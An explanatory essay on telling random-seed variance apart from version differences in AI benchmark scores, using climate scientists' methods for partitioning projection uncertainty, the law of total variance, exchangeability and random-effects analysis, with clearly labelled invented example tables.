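# Random-seed variance and model-version differences in AI benchmark scores

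## Benchmark scores, training runs and model versions

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and developers often publish it when they release a new model. A version difference is a gap in scores caused by something the developer changed on purpose, such as the training data or the size of the model. Scores also vary because training involves randomness, so the same procedure can produce a better model on one run than on another. This spread is called seed variance. Telling the two apart requires repeated training, which is expensive, and most developers publish the score of a single model. Climate scientists have a related problem with their simulations, and a method for dividing the spread among its sources.

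### From recipe to score

A benchmark consists of test items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), defines a test item as an individual question or problem, and a trial as a single attempt at solving one. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one trial and wrong on the next. Its score also depends on which items happen to be in the benchmark. Evaluation noise is the variation that these two sources cause in the measured score of an unchanged model. The model's true score is its average score over an unlimited number of trials on all the items of the kind that the benchmark samples.

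A recipe is what the developer specifies before training starts. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, define it as "everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw". That covers the data, the procedure, the software and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each learning step). The same procedure applied to new data counts as a new recipe.

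A training run is one complete execution of the recipe. It adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. In a typical run, the weights begin at random values and the training examples arrive in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to act in simulated worlds, the seed also fixes the random numbers used to choose the actions an agent tries while learning. Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same model, because different hardware or a different version of the software library can change the outcome, as Choi and colleagues point out.

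A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in a training run, and a released model is one checkpoint. A version is a model released under its own name or number, normally trained with a different recipe from its predecessor.

"Seed" can refer to the random numbers used in training a model or to those used in generating its answers. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for models that handle images and text, has a table headed "seed variance". Its figures come from testing one finished model three times without retraining it, so they measure part of the evaluation noise and don't show how a new training run would change the scores.

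The invented scores below are for a developer that releases three versions of a model and, unusually, trains each recipe three times. There is no evaluation noise, so every entry is a true score. The developer released the first run of each version.

| Version | Run 1 (released) | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 61 | 61 | 62 | 2 |
| 2 | 61 | 67 | 67 | 65 | 8 |
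| 3 | 69 | 66 | 69 | 68 | 2 |

The public scores for versions 1, 2 and 3 are 64, 61 and 69. They make version 2 look three points worse than version 1, and version 3 look eight points better than version 2. The mean score, however, rises by three points with each new version.

Real spreads can be smaller or larger than these. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of one recipe for a model with 3 billion weights scored within 1.6 points of each other on a grammar test. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) further trained an existing model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

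### Variance and how it divides

The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. For version 2 the distances from 65 are −4, 2 and 2, their squares are 16, 4 and 4, and the average of those is 8. (This treats the three runs as all the runs that the recipe could produce. To estimate the variance of a larger population from a sample of three, one divides the sum of squares by two instead of three, which gives 12.)

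The standard deviation, here about 2.8, is the square root of the variance. It is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the score, but variances add when independent sources of variation combine. Papers do not always distinguish the two. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models that differed only in the seed for their initial weights, and reported a standard deviation as "seed variance". Readers need to square that figure before adding it to other variances.

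The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. It describes how much a computed average would move if someone repeated the whole measurement. For a benchmark whose items are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items, drawn independently. A score of 65% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.5 points. On the 164 items of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it would be 3.7 points. About 95% of the time the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score.

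Miller's formula accounts for the choice of items and the randomness of the answers for one checkpoint, but not for how the score would change with another seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos discovered this variation after weeks of comparing recipes on one run each. The usual error bar for their 1,000 items was ±3.4 points, but their three runs of a single recipe differed by up to 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Two of those runs scored nearly the same and the third scored far lower, so they give little indication of how often such a bad run occurs, but they do show that the error bar omitted a large source of variation.

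The law of total variance divides the overall spread in a table like the invented one above. Pick one of the nine runs at random, and let Y be its score and V the version it belongs to. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | V)] + Var(E[Y | V])

where E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "within a given". In words, the total variance equals the average of the variances within the versions plus the variance of the version means.

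In the table, the variances within the versions are 2, 8 and 2, which average to 4. The version means are 62, 65 and 68. Their squared distances from the overall mean of 65 are 9, 0 and 9, so their variance is 6. By the law, the total variance is 4 + 6 = 10. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the nine scores' squared distances from 65 add up to 90, and 90 divided by 9 is 10. Seeds account for 40% of the variance and versions for 60%.

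It works because the cross terms cancel. Each score's distance from 65 is its version mean's distance from 65 plus the score's own distance from that version mean. For the first run of version 3, this is 4 = 3 + 1. Squaring the sum gives the two squares and a cross term, 2 × 3 × 1. Distances from a mean always sum to zero, so the cross terms for the whole row, 2 × 3 × (1 − 2 + 1), add up to zero and leave only the squares.

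The law is arithmetic and holds for any such table, wherever the numbers came from, but this also limits what it can show. The variance between versions would still be 6 if the means had come in the order 68, 62, 65, although a reader of benchmark scores would interpret an erratic record differently from steady progress. The variance also doesn't predict how far version 4 will lie from the others. And if each recipe could produce many more runs than the three in its row, then 62, 65 and 68 are only estimates of the recipe means, and the spread between them includes a little of the seed variance.

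### What the score is for

Whether averaging over more training runs helps depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST warns that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Both quantities concern a model that already exists. Once the randomness of training is included, a reader might want to know three things.

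**How good is this released checkpoint?** This is the question that matters to someone about to use it. For version 2, the answer is 61. The other two runs reached 67, but the developer did not release them, so an average over all three would describe models that the user cannot have. More items and more trials make the answer more precise, but more training runs do not.

**How good is this recipe on average?** A researcher who wants to know whether a change to the training data was worth making needs the recipe mean, the average true score over all the runs that the recipe could produce. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, put the distinction as one between an artifact and the procedure that created it. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times with different seeds, so that others could draw conclusions about the procedure. Their summary of it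 is

θ = E[L(S)]

where L(S) is the expected performance of the model that seed S produces. Averaging over runs is the right tool here, and the estimate closes in on θ as independent runs accumulate.

A single released score is a weak estimate of the recipe mean, and it can be biased. Choi and colleagues examined the model cards, the public descriptions that accompany released models, of 300 language models that developers had adapted by further training. Only three cards report results from more than one run, and two state that the released model was the best of three seeds. If the developer in the invented example had also released the best of three seeds, the public scores would have been 64, 67 and 69, each one or two points above its recipe mean. In a random sample of 200 models, 110 list the seed, and 92 of those list 42, the usual default of the training software. Readers can use a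 listed seed to attempt the run again, but not to work out how other seeds would have scored.

Companies that retrain a model for each customer need to know how good the next run will be, and anyone waiting for a developer's next release wants to know the same about the next version. Even an exact recipe mean doesn't tell them. The mean of version 2 is 65, but none of its runs scores 65. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs of a model that detects invented answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, roughly one in five fell below the level they required, and the mean lay in between, where there were almost no runs. They would prefer that developers report how often a run misses a required level, since more runs make the mean more precise without changing what it measures. The next version is harder to predict because the recipe itself will change, and repeating the runs of versions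 1 to 3 does not reveal what the developer will change or how well it will work.

### The meanings of "reducible"

Climate scientists divide the uncertainty in their projections into internal variability (the chaotic variation between simulations of one climate model), differences between models, and uncertainty about future emissions. They call a part reducible if better knowledge could remove it. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, describe the differences between models as reducible in principle, because they arise from imperfections in the models. They regard internal variability as irreducible once the influence of the starting conditions has faded, which takes a few years at most for the atmosphere. Climate science cannot remove the uncertainty about emissions either, because emissions depend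 on what societies decide. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, however, expect that starting simulations from ocean observations can reduce the uncertainty from internal variability for the next decade or so, though not further ahead.

In statistics, it is also natural to call a part reducible if it shrinks as one averages over more runs. The same part can be reducible in one sense and irreducible in the other. Lehner and colleagues, for example, average over many simulations from one climate model to estimate how it responds to a given path of emissions. Internal variability, which they call irreducible, largely cancels out of the average. The difference between two climate models does not cancel, however many simulations each contributes.

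Seed variance behaves like internal variability in this respect. A developer who averages thirty runs of a recipe will know its mean fairly well but still cannot tell whether the next run will land above or below it. "Reducible by averaging" is the safer phrase for the error in the mean, and it does not apply to the result of any single run.

Papers on evaluation noise use "irreducible" in another way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the law of total variance to a single model, with questions in place of versions. One part of the variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and the other from some questions being harder than others. Wang calls the second part irreducible because averaging over repeated answers does not reduce it. Miller calls the same quantity immutable because it is a property of the population of questions,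 but adds that using more questions is the simplest way to reduce the error in the score.

In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly over the questions, from never right to always right. The variance due to the choice of questions is then 1/12, and the variance due to randomness in the answers is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. More repetitions can cut it by at most two thirds, and only a longer benchmark can reduce it further.

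## How climate scientists divide the uncertainty in projections

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Scientists use it to project how the climate would change under an assumed path of future greenhouse gas emissions, called an emissions scenario. Projections for the same year differ because of internal variability, differences between models and the choice of scenario. Hawkins and Sutton devised a simple way to estimate how much of the spread comes from each.

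### Fitting a curve to each simulation

Hawkins and Sutton used one simulation for each pairing of 15 models and three emissions scenarios (high, medium and low), 45 in all. The simulations came from the third phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), for which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Without repeat simulations, Hawkins and Sutton could not measure chance variation directly, so they assumed that the effect of emissions changes smoothly over time.

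To each simulation they fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a smooth curve that can change direction up to three times, over the years 1950 to 2099. The curve is their estimate of the forced response, the change that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause. The wiggles around the curve count as internal variability. For model m, scenario s and year t,

X(m, s, t) = i(m, s) + x(m, s, t) + ε(m, s, t)

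where X is the simulated temperature, i is a reference temperature (usually the average for 1971–2000), x is the smooth change relative to it, and ε is the residual, the part that the curve misses. The components of the uncertainty are then

I = average of ε² over all models, scenarios and years

M(t) = average over scenarios of Var_m[x(m, s, t)]

S(t) = Var_s[average over models of x(m, s, t)]

T(t) = I + M(t) + S(t)

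Var_m is the variance across models within one scenario, and Var_s is the variance across scenarios. I is internal variability, M is model uncertainty, S is scenario uncertainty and T is the total. These versions leave out the weights that Hawkins and Sutton gave the models according to how closely they reproduced the observed warming up to 2000. That warming was 0.25 °C above the 1971–2000 average, and a model that missed it by 0.25 °C counted half as much as one that matched exactly. The weights made little difference to the results.

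A made-up example with two models and two scenarios shows how the formulas work. Each entry is the forced warming, in °C, in some future decade.

| | Low emissions | High emissions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Under low emissions, each model's projection is 0.5 °C from the scenario mean, so the variance is 0.25. Under high emissions, each is 1.5 °C away, so the variance is 2.25. M is the average of the two, 1.25. Each scenario mean is 1.5 °C from the overall mean of 3 °C, so S is 2.25. If internal variability has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, I is 0.25 and the total variance is 3.75. Scenarios account for 60% of the total variance, models for 33% and internal variability for 7%.

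The method treats the three sources as independent and internal variability as constant over time. It measures how far the simulations are from each other, which Hawkins and Sutton call spread, not how far they are from the climate that eventually occurs. If all 15 models shared a mistake, M would not include it. Hawkins and Sutton think each of their estimates is probably a lower limit.

### Replacing the curve with repeated simulations

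The polynomial works poorly where the climate has slow natural swings. Some of these last for decades, and a curve fitted to a single simulation includes them in the estimated effect of emissions. Because the swings differ between simulations, the curves differ too, and the method counts some internal variability as a difference between models.

A single-model initial-condition large ensemble, a set of typically 30 to 100 simulations from one model under one scenario, avoids the problem. *A range of outcomes* (Deser and Phillips, 2023) describes two ways to make one. Modellers can alter the starting air temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ °C, roughly the computer's rounding error, or begin each simulation from a different state of the ocean. The atmosphere's starting state has no predictable effect after about a month, and the ocean's has none after a few years to a couple of decades. From then on,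 the simulations share a forced response but have unrelated internal variability. Averaging them at each point in time cancels most of the internal variability and leaves an estimate of the forced response, without assuming its shape. A few simulations are enough for ocean heat content, where the forced change is large compared with the noise, but extremes of temperature and rainfall may need 20 to 30.

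Lehner and colleagues used seven such ensembles, each from a different model and containing 16 to 100 simulations. They calculated I as the variance among the simulations of one model, averaged over the seven models, and M as the variance among the seven ensemble averages. They took S from 28 models in the fifth phase of CMIP because few of the ensembles covered more than one scenario.

Lehner and colleagues also used the ensembles to test the old method. They treated the simulations in one ensemble as if each came from a different model, fitted a polynomial to each, and calculated M. Because the simulations all came from one model, M should be zero, and anything above zero is an error of the method. For global temperature, the error peaked at about 10% of the total uncertainty around 2020 (8% to 20%, depending on the ensemble) and fell below 5% by 2040. They conclude that the error is generally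 under 20% for global averages, although it reached about 25% for global rainfall in the 2020s. Regional errors were larger, up to 50% for temperature over the British Isles. Using many models partly makes up for this, because errors in the individual curves then have less effect on the estimated variance across them.

The choice of method matters most for local rainfall. Averaged across locations worldwide, differences between models accounted for 59% of the uncertainty four decades ahead when Lehner and colleagues used polynomials, and 34% when they used ensembles.

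Such data have become easier to get. The *Multi-Model Large Ensemble Archive (MMLEA) Version 2*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, holds ensembles from 18 models, with between 6 and 100 simulations each. Averaging a smaller ensemble still leaves some noise. With n simulations per model, the average keeps 1/n of the internal variance, so the variance among the models' averages is roughly M + I/n instead of M. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, used five simulations per model, so their estimate of model uncertainty included about a fifth of the internal variance. They repeated the calculation with a random-effects model, a statistical method that corrects for this, and got smaller estimates but the same conclusions.

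Internal variability does not average out when each model is run only once. *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections depends on global and regional climate* (2026) uses a single simulation for each of 31 combinations of a global and a regional model, so the shares of uncertainty it credits to the models include some internal variability. Averaging over ten years reduces this variability, but it remains substantial even in 20-year averages. *Importance of internal variability for climate model assessment* (2023) warns that a large ensemble is needed to show convincingly that a new generation of models is better than the last.

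### How the shares change over the century

For global temperature, Lehner and colleagues found the same sequence as Hawkins and Sutton. The largest source of uncertainty is internal variability at first, then differences between models, and from about the middle of the century the choice of scenario. The table gives their results for local temperature in the sixth phase of CMIP, averaged over the globe. The figures for internal variability are 100% minus the other two.

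| Decade | Internal variability | Models | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

Internal variability stays about the same in degrees, but its share of the total uncertainty falls because scenario and model uncertainty grow. Differences between scenarios are small at first because their emissions have had little time to diverge, and differences between models grow as the warming continues.

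Hawkins and Sutton also divided the total uncertainty, expressed as a 90% range (1.65 × √T), by the average projected warming. For warming measured since 2000, this ratio is smallest about 40 years ahead. It is larger before then because the warming is still small compared with the noise and the model differences, and larger later because the scenarios spread out.

Each source's share of the uncertainty depends on what is being projected. In a summary of their work on rainfall, Hawkins and Sutton attributed 60–85% of the uncertainty in June–August rainfall for the next decade to internal variability, compared with about half for temperature in most regions. Lehner and colleagues found that internal variability still accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty in winter rainfall near Seattle at the end of the century. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme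 events* (Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp, 2022) covers days so hot or so wet that a place would expect only one every ten years. Internal variability dominated the uncertainty in projections of hot days for the next two decades, and of very wet days throughout the century in most regions.

The shares also depend on the simulations used. With models from the fifth phase of CMIP, scenarios account for 31% of the uncertainty in 2015–2024, compared with 2% in the sixth. One reason is that the scenarios split after 2005 in the fifth phase and after 2014 in the sixth. Models also differ in how much their simulated climates vary. At the start of the century, the share of internal variability in global temperature can shift by almost 50 percentage points depending on which of the seven ensembles is used to estimate it.

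### When models respond differently to a scenario

In the invented table, model B is 1 °C warmer than model A under low emissions and 3 °C warmer under high emissions. If we reported the difference between the models as a single number, we would lose this information. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

*A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions* (Yip, Ferro and colleagues, 2011) uses analysis of variance (ANOVA) to separate out the interaction between model and scenario. It treats each simulated temperature change as the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, a scenario effect, their interaction, and a residual for the individual simulation. In the example, model B is on average 1 °C above the overall mean of 3 °C, and high emissions are 1.5 °C above it. Adding both effects to the mean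 gives 5.5 °C for model B under high emissions. The simulated warming is 6 °C, so the interaction is 0.5 °C. The other three entries also differ from their sums by 0.5 °C, up or down, so the variance of the interaction is 0.25. The variance of the model means, 2 and 4, is 1. The two variances add up to 1.25, the M of the earlier calculation, so Hawkins and Sutton's model uncertainty includes the interaction without showing it separately.

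Yip and colleagues applied this to the only seven models in the archive that had a second simulation for every scenario. With three scenarios and two simulations of each, they had 42 simulations in all. They used the repeated simulations instead of the polynomial to estimate internal variability, which allowed it to change over time. It was nearly constant, as Hawkins and Sutton had assumed. The interaction grew to about 5% of the total within two decades and eventually exceeded internal variability. For example, one American model, CCSM3, was relatively cool under low emissions and relatively warm under high emissions. Including the interaction gives similar conclusions, however, so Lehner and colleagues left it out.

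Two simulations are very few for estimating a variance. Yip and colleagues divided the sum of squares by two, as if the pair were the whole population. If the pair is instead a sample from an unlimited number of possible simulations, their figure for internal variability is half what it should be. Some models had more than two simulations, and when Northrop later reran the analysis for all 97,200 ways of choosing pairs, the results differed noticeably. Yip and colleagues accepted this sensitivity in *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty'"* (2013). They checked six of the possible selections, found that their main conclusions held, and advised against designing projects with only one simulation per model.

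Climate scientists have treated repeated simulations as a random sample, but not the models or scenarios. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning that it contains whatever models the centres have built, some of which are related. Variances calculated from it describe only those models and scenarios. Applying them to models that nobody has built requires a further assumption, and the same is true of AI model versions.

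### What better knowledge could remove

Model uncertainty is reducible in principle, since models that represented clouds, oceans and ice correctly would agree on how the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Blanusa and colleagues calculate how much perfect models would help. They set M to zero, call what remains the ideal total, and compare standard deviations:

maximum improvement = 1 − √(T_ideal / T)

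In the invented example, removing M cuts the total variance by a third, from 3.75 to 2.5, but narrows the range of projected temperatures by only 18%. Where internal variability dominates, as it does for extreme rainfall in most places, even perfect models would hardly narrow the range.

Progress on M has been slow. Hawkins and Sutton concede that between 1990 and their paper, scientists barely narrowed the uncertainty about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Some researchers argue that feedbacks in the climate make this unavoidable. Hawkins and Sutton reply that warming over the next few decades depends less on climate sensitivity, and that there is no evidence that research has reached a limit. Eleven years later, Lehner and colleagues found that projections from the newer models differed more than those from the previous generation,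 largely because some of the newer models warmed much faster. Giving less weight to models that had overstated past warming removed part of the increase.

M can be small because the models learned from the same data, so a small M is not evidence that they can simulate a warmer climate. Landsberg and colleagues compared five conventional climate models with five AI models trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For monthly temperatures over land, the variance between models was 2.18 °C² for the conventional models and 0.73 °C² for the AI models, probably because the AI models had all learned the same seasonal cycle. When the researchers made the sea surface 2 °C warmer than in the training data, the variance between the AI models roughly doubled, and one of them simulated cooling across much of the world's land.

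Observations of the present climate reduce the uncertainty from internal variability only for a while, because chaos magnifies even the smallest errors in them. In one UK Met Office forecasting system, starting from the observed state of the climate halved the variance of the error in global temperature for the first decade. Hawkins and Sutton assume the benefit disappears by year 20.

Scientists can still measure internal variability and predict how it will change. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (Gruber, Funk and colleagues, 2026) measures it by subtracting one simulation in an ensemble from another. ("Aleatoric" describes randomness that further knowledge cannot remove.) Both simulations have the same forced response, so subtraction cancels it and leaves the difference between two independent random parts. If each part has variance σ², the average squared difference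 is 2σ². Using 50 simulations for Spain and Portugal, Gruber and colleagues found that the water balance (rainfall minus potential evaporation) becomes less variable in the regions and seasons most prone to drought, and that the decrease is larger at 3 °C of global warming. When the water balance varies less around a dry average, fewer wet spells interrupt a drought.

### Averages that are not forecasts

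An ensemble average estimates the forced response, but the world will have only one climate, which also includes internal variability. Deser and Phillips describe the observed record as one "member" of a larger set of histories that could have happened under the same emissions. Suppose model A in the invented example is perfect and emissions are high. The forced warming is 3 °C, and the average of 100 simulations would typically be within 0.05 °C of it. If internal variability follows a bell curve, the actual warming still has a 5% chance of falling outside the range from 2 to 4 °C. A thousand simulations would estimate the forced response more precisely but would not narrow that range.

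Averaging over different models may not cancel their errors. Hawkins and Sutton warn against assuming that the average of all their simulations is the best prediction, or even an unbiased one.

An average over scenarios is harder still to interpret. The scenarios are what-if cases to which their designers attach no probabilities, not even equal ones, so a variance across them, unlike the variance I, does not measure how often anything will happen. Hawkins and Sutton drew their uncertainty ranges around an average of all three scenarios, and critics objected that it looked like a best estimate. Lehner and colleagues agree that the average is no more likely than any single scenario, and they changed how they drew the ranges. Blanusa and colleagues point out that people planning to cut emissions often consider one scenario at a time, since their decisions help determine which one comes true.

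The size of S also depends on which scenarios the designers include. If the invented example had a third scenario midway between the other two, with a mean warming of 3 °C, S would fall from 2.25 to 1.5, although nobody would know any more about future emissions. In the scenarios for the seventh phase of CMIP, published in 2026, the highest emissions are lower than in earlier sets and the lowest path no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, a consortium of modellers who work on such scenarios. S will therefore differ from its value in earlier phases even for an unchanged climate model.

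## Whether seeds and versions can be treated as random draws

Whether the variance of three training runs or three model versions indicates anything about a fourth depends on how the first three were produced. If they are random draws from a larger population, their variance estimates the population's variance, and a fourth draw will probably land in the same range. Training runs that differ only in their seed come close to being random draws, but versions do not, because developers choose what goes into each one and build it on the last.

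### Exchangeability

Statisticians call quantities exchangeable if shuffling their labels leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Before testing, the scores of two runs of version 2 in the invented table of benchmark scores are exchangeable. A score of 61 for run 1 and 67 for run 2 is exactly as likely as the reverse, since seeds are arbitrary numbers and nothing else distinguishes the runs. The version means are not exchangeable. Most people would consider means of 62, 65, 68 from three successive versions more likely than 68, 65, 62, because developers try to improve their models.

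Exchangeable quantities need not be independent. Someone who does not know the recipe mean, and sees the first run score 61, will lower their expectations for the second. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) gives the general form for K members of a weather forecast ensemble:

f(x₁, …, x_K) = ∫ g(z) f(x₁ | z) ⋯ f(x_K | z) dz

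Here f is a probability density, z is whatever the members have in common, and g describes the uncertainty about z. For runs of one recipe, z includes the recipe mean. Once z is known, one run's score provides no further information about another's.

Second-order exchangeability is a weaker condition. According to *Definition of Term*, in the manual for the statistics program mogp-emulator, it requires only that every member have the same expected value and variance, and that every pair have the same covariance (a measure of how closely two quantities vary together). Versions don't meet even this condition, because later versions have higher expected scores and neighbouring versions have more in common than distant ones.

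An analyst who assumes exchangeability commits to ignoring the order of the data. If five releases fail a task and the next five pass it, the analysis must treat that sequence the same as any other ordering of five failures and five passes. In the discussion at *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a statistics blog post, one contributor calls the assumption unreasonable to believe but possibly still helpful for an analysis.

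### Fixed and random effects

In the analysis of variance, a version's effect is the difference between its mean and the overall mean. Textbooks divide effects into fixed and random, but Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, found five definitions of these terms in use, some of them incompatible. Under one definition, effects are random if the analyst is interested in the population behind them. Under another, they are fixed if the sample includes the whole population. The three versions in the table are therefore random under the first definition if the reader wants to predict version 4, and fixed under the second because no other versions exist.

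Gelman avoids the argument by asking which variance the analyst wants. The finite-population variance describes the units at hand, while the superpopulation variance describes the population they came from, and therefore the uncertainty about a new unit. The two can have the same estimate, but the superpopulation variance is much less certain. With two units and plenty of data on each, an analyst knows the difference between them precisely but still knows little about other units.

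Three versions with mean scores of 62, 65 and 68 have a standard deviation of 3 points, using Gelman's method of dividing the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of units. If the means are exact, this is exactly the spread of those three versions. If the versions are instead treated as random draws from a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for that curve's standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 19 points. With 25 draws, the number of times Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, the interval would run from 22% below the estimate to 39% above it. A developer can do more runs, but the number of versions it has already released is fixed.

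Some statisticians think the superpopulation is nearly always what matters. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* describes the finite-population variance as rarely interesting, and notes that economists looking for a general law often treat even the 50 US states as part of a larger, hypothetical population. Gelman replies in *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* that superpopulation variances are inherently hard to estimate from as few as five units. Forecasting the next version's score requires a superpopulation variance, but most developers have only a handful of comparable versions to estimate it from.

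### Matching the climate terms to AI

The table pairs each climate term with its closest equivalent in AI evaluation. Versions appear twice because they share features with both climate models and scenarios.

| Climate science | AI evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny change to the starting state | Seed | A seed usually also fixes the order of the data, so it affects training throughout |
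| One simulation in an ensemble | One training run | A simulation produces a history, a run produces a model |
| Internal variability | Seed variance | The real climate varies too, whereas seed variance exists only because of how developers train models |
| Forced response | Recipe mean | The forced response changes over the simulated years |
| Observed climate | Released checkpoint | A developer can train several models and choose one |
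| Measurement error | Evaluation noise | An evaluator can repeat a test, but nobody can measure a past day again |
| Climate model | Version | Climate models all have the same target |
| Emissions scenario | Version | Modellers run many climate models under each scenario |

Seeds are the best match. Developers do not know which seed will lead to a high score, just as climate modellers do not know which tiny change to a starting temperature will lead to a warm decade.

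Versions resemble climate scenarios in that people choose what goes into them, and nobody can assign a probability to the choice. Hewitt, Booth and colleagues (2016) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Future Projections of the Carbon Cycle* that the designers of their four scenarios picked them from hundreds to cover most of the published range of future warming influences. But a scenario is external to the climate models, so modellers can run every model under it and separate its effect from the model's. A developer can separate a version's effect this way only by making the same change to several recipes. Also, at most one of the scenarios will come true, whereas all of a developer's versions exist.

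Like climate models, AI model versions are different systems, each with its own mean and its own variation from run to run. Climate models are all meant to represent the same planet, so where they disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Climate scientists regard the differences between their models as reducible in principle, but this idea does not apply to AI versions, because developers intend them to differ. Perfect knowledge of how training works would not remove the difference between version 1 and version 3.

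### Order, ancestry and selection

Someone who knew only the release dates of two model versions would expect the later one to score higher, so versions are not exchangeable. They would not be exchangeable even if developers made no progress on average.

One reason is that a new recipe usually keeps much of the previous one's data and code, and training sometimes starts from the previous weights. Suppose that each version changes the previous version's recipe mean by an independent random amount with variance c, as likely to lower it as to raise it. The difference between versions 1 and 2 then has variance c, and the difference between versions 1 and 10 has variance 9c. In an exchangeable set, this variance would be the same for every pair.

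Released versions also differ from random draws because developers choose what to release. Suppose a developer's candidate versions are exchangeable, but it releases a candidate only if it scores higher than every earlier release. If the candidates score 65, 63, 67, 66 and 70, the public sees only 65, 67 and 70. Three different scores can come in six orders, but this rule allows only the rising one. Public scores would therefore rise with every release even though the candidates had no trend. The only sign of this would be that releases become rarer, because the tenth candidate, for example, has a one in ten chance of beating the previous nine.

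### How a trend inflates the variance between versions

When scores follow a trend, the variance between versions depends on the period the analyst examines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

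Suppose that a developer follows this trend exactly and releases one version a month. It is convenient to count in doublings, so that each version is 1/3.6, or about 0.28, above the last. The variance of n equally spaced numbers, one unit apart, is

(n² − 1)/12

For 12 monthly releases, the variance is 11.9 and the standard deviation is 3.45 months, or 0.96 doublings at 3.6 months per doubling. For 24 monthly releases, the standard deviation is 6.92 months, or 1.92 doublings. A window twice as long gives about twice the standard deviation and four times the variance, even though the developer has not changed its pace or how it builds models.

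Using 24 runs of a recipe instead of 12 gives a better estimate of the same seed variance. When scores follow a steady trend across versions, the variance between versions does not converge as more are added, because each new version extends the period covered.

The shares of the total variance change as well. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.5 doublings (an invented figure), seeds would account for 21% of the variance over one year and 6% over two. The shares in climate projections also depend on time, but climate scientists state the decade each one applies to. A claim that versions account for some percentage of the variance in benchmark scores likewise needs to state the period it covers. Gelman makes the general point about factors whose levels have an order, such as the rows of a field. If there are five rows, numbered from −2 to 2, an analyst who wants a superpopulation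 must first specify its range, such as −2.5 to 2.5.

### The case for treating versions as random anyway

A random-effects analysis can be appropriate even when the seeds or versions were chosen deliberately. Gelman quotes the statistician Yates, who wrote in 1967 that the logic is the same whether the experimenter picks the levels of a factor at random or on purpose. Gelman recommends treating every set of effects as draws from a bell curve and estimating the curve's variance from the data. One advantage is that this pulls noisy estimates towards the overall average, which usually makes them more accurate.

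The invented table shows how this affects versions. Treating the three runs of each version as a sample gives an estimated seed variance of 6, so a mean of three runs has an error variance of 2. Subtracting this from 9, the variance of the version means, leaves an estimated variance of 7 between recipes. The analysis therefore keeps 7/9 of each version's distance from the overall mean of 65, which lowers version 3 from 68 to 67.3 and raises version 1 from 62 to 62.7. This would be a sensible correction for luck if the versions were exchangeable, but if the developer is improving by three points a release, it makes the newest model look worse because older ones were worse. The same analysis predicts 65 for version 4, while extending the trend gives 71.

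*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) leaves out one climate model at a time and predicts its results from the rest. We can apply the same check here by predicting each version's mean from the average of the other two. The prediction is 4.5 points too high for version 1, exactly right for version 2 and 4.5 points too low for version 3. These errors follow the release order, which is a sign that the order matters.

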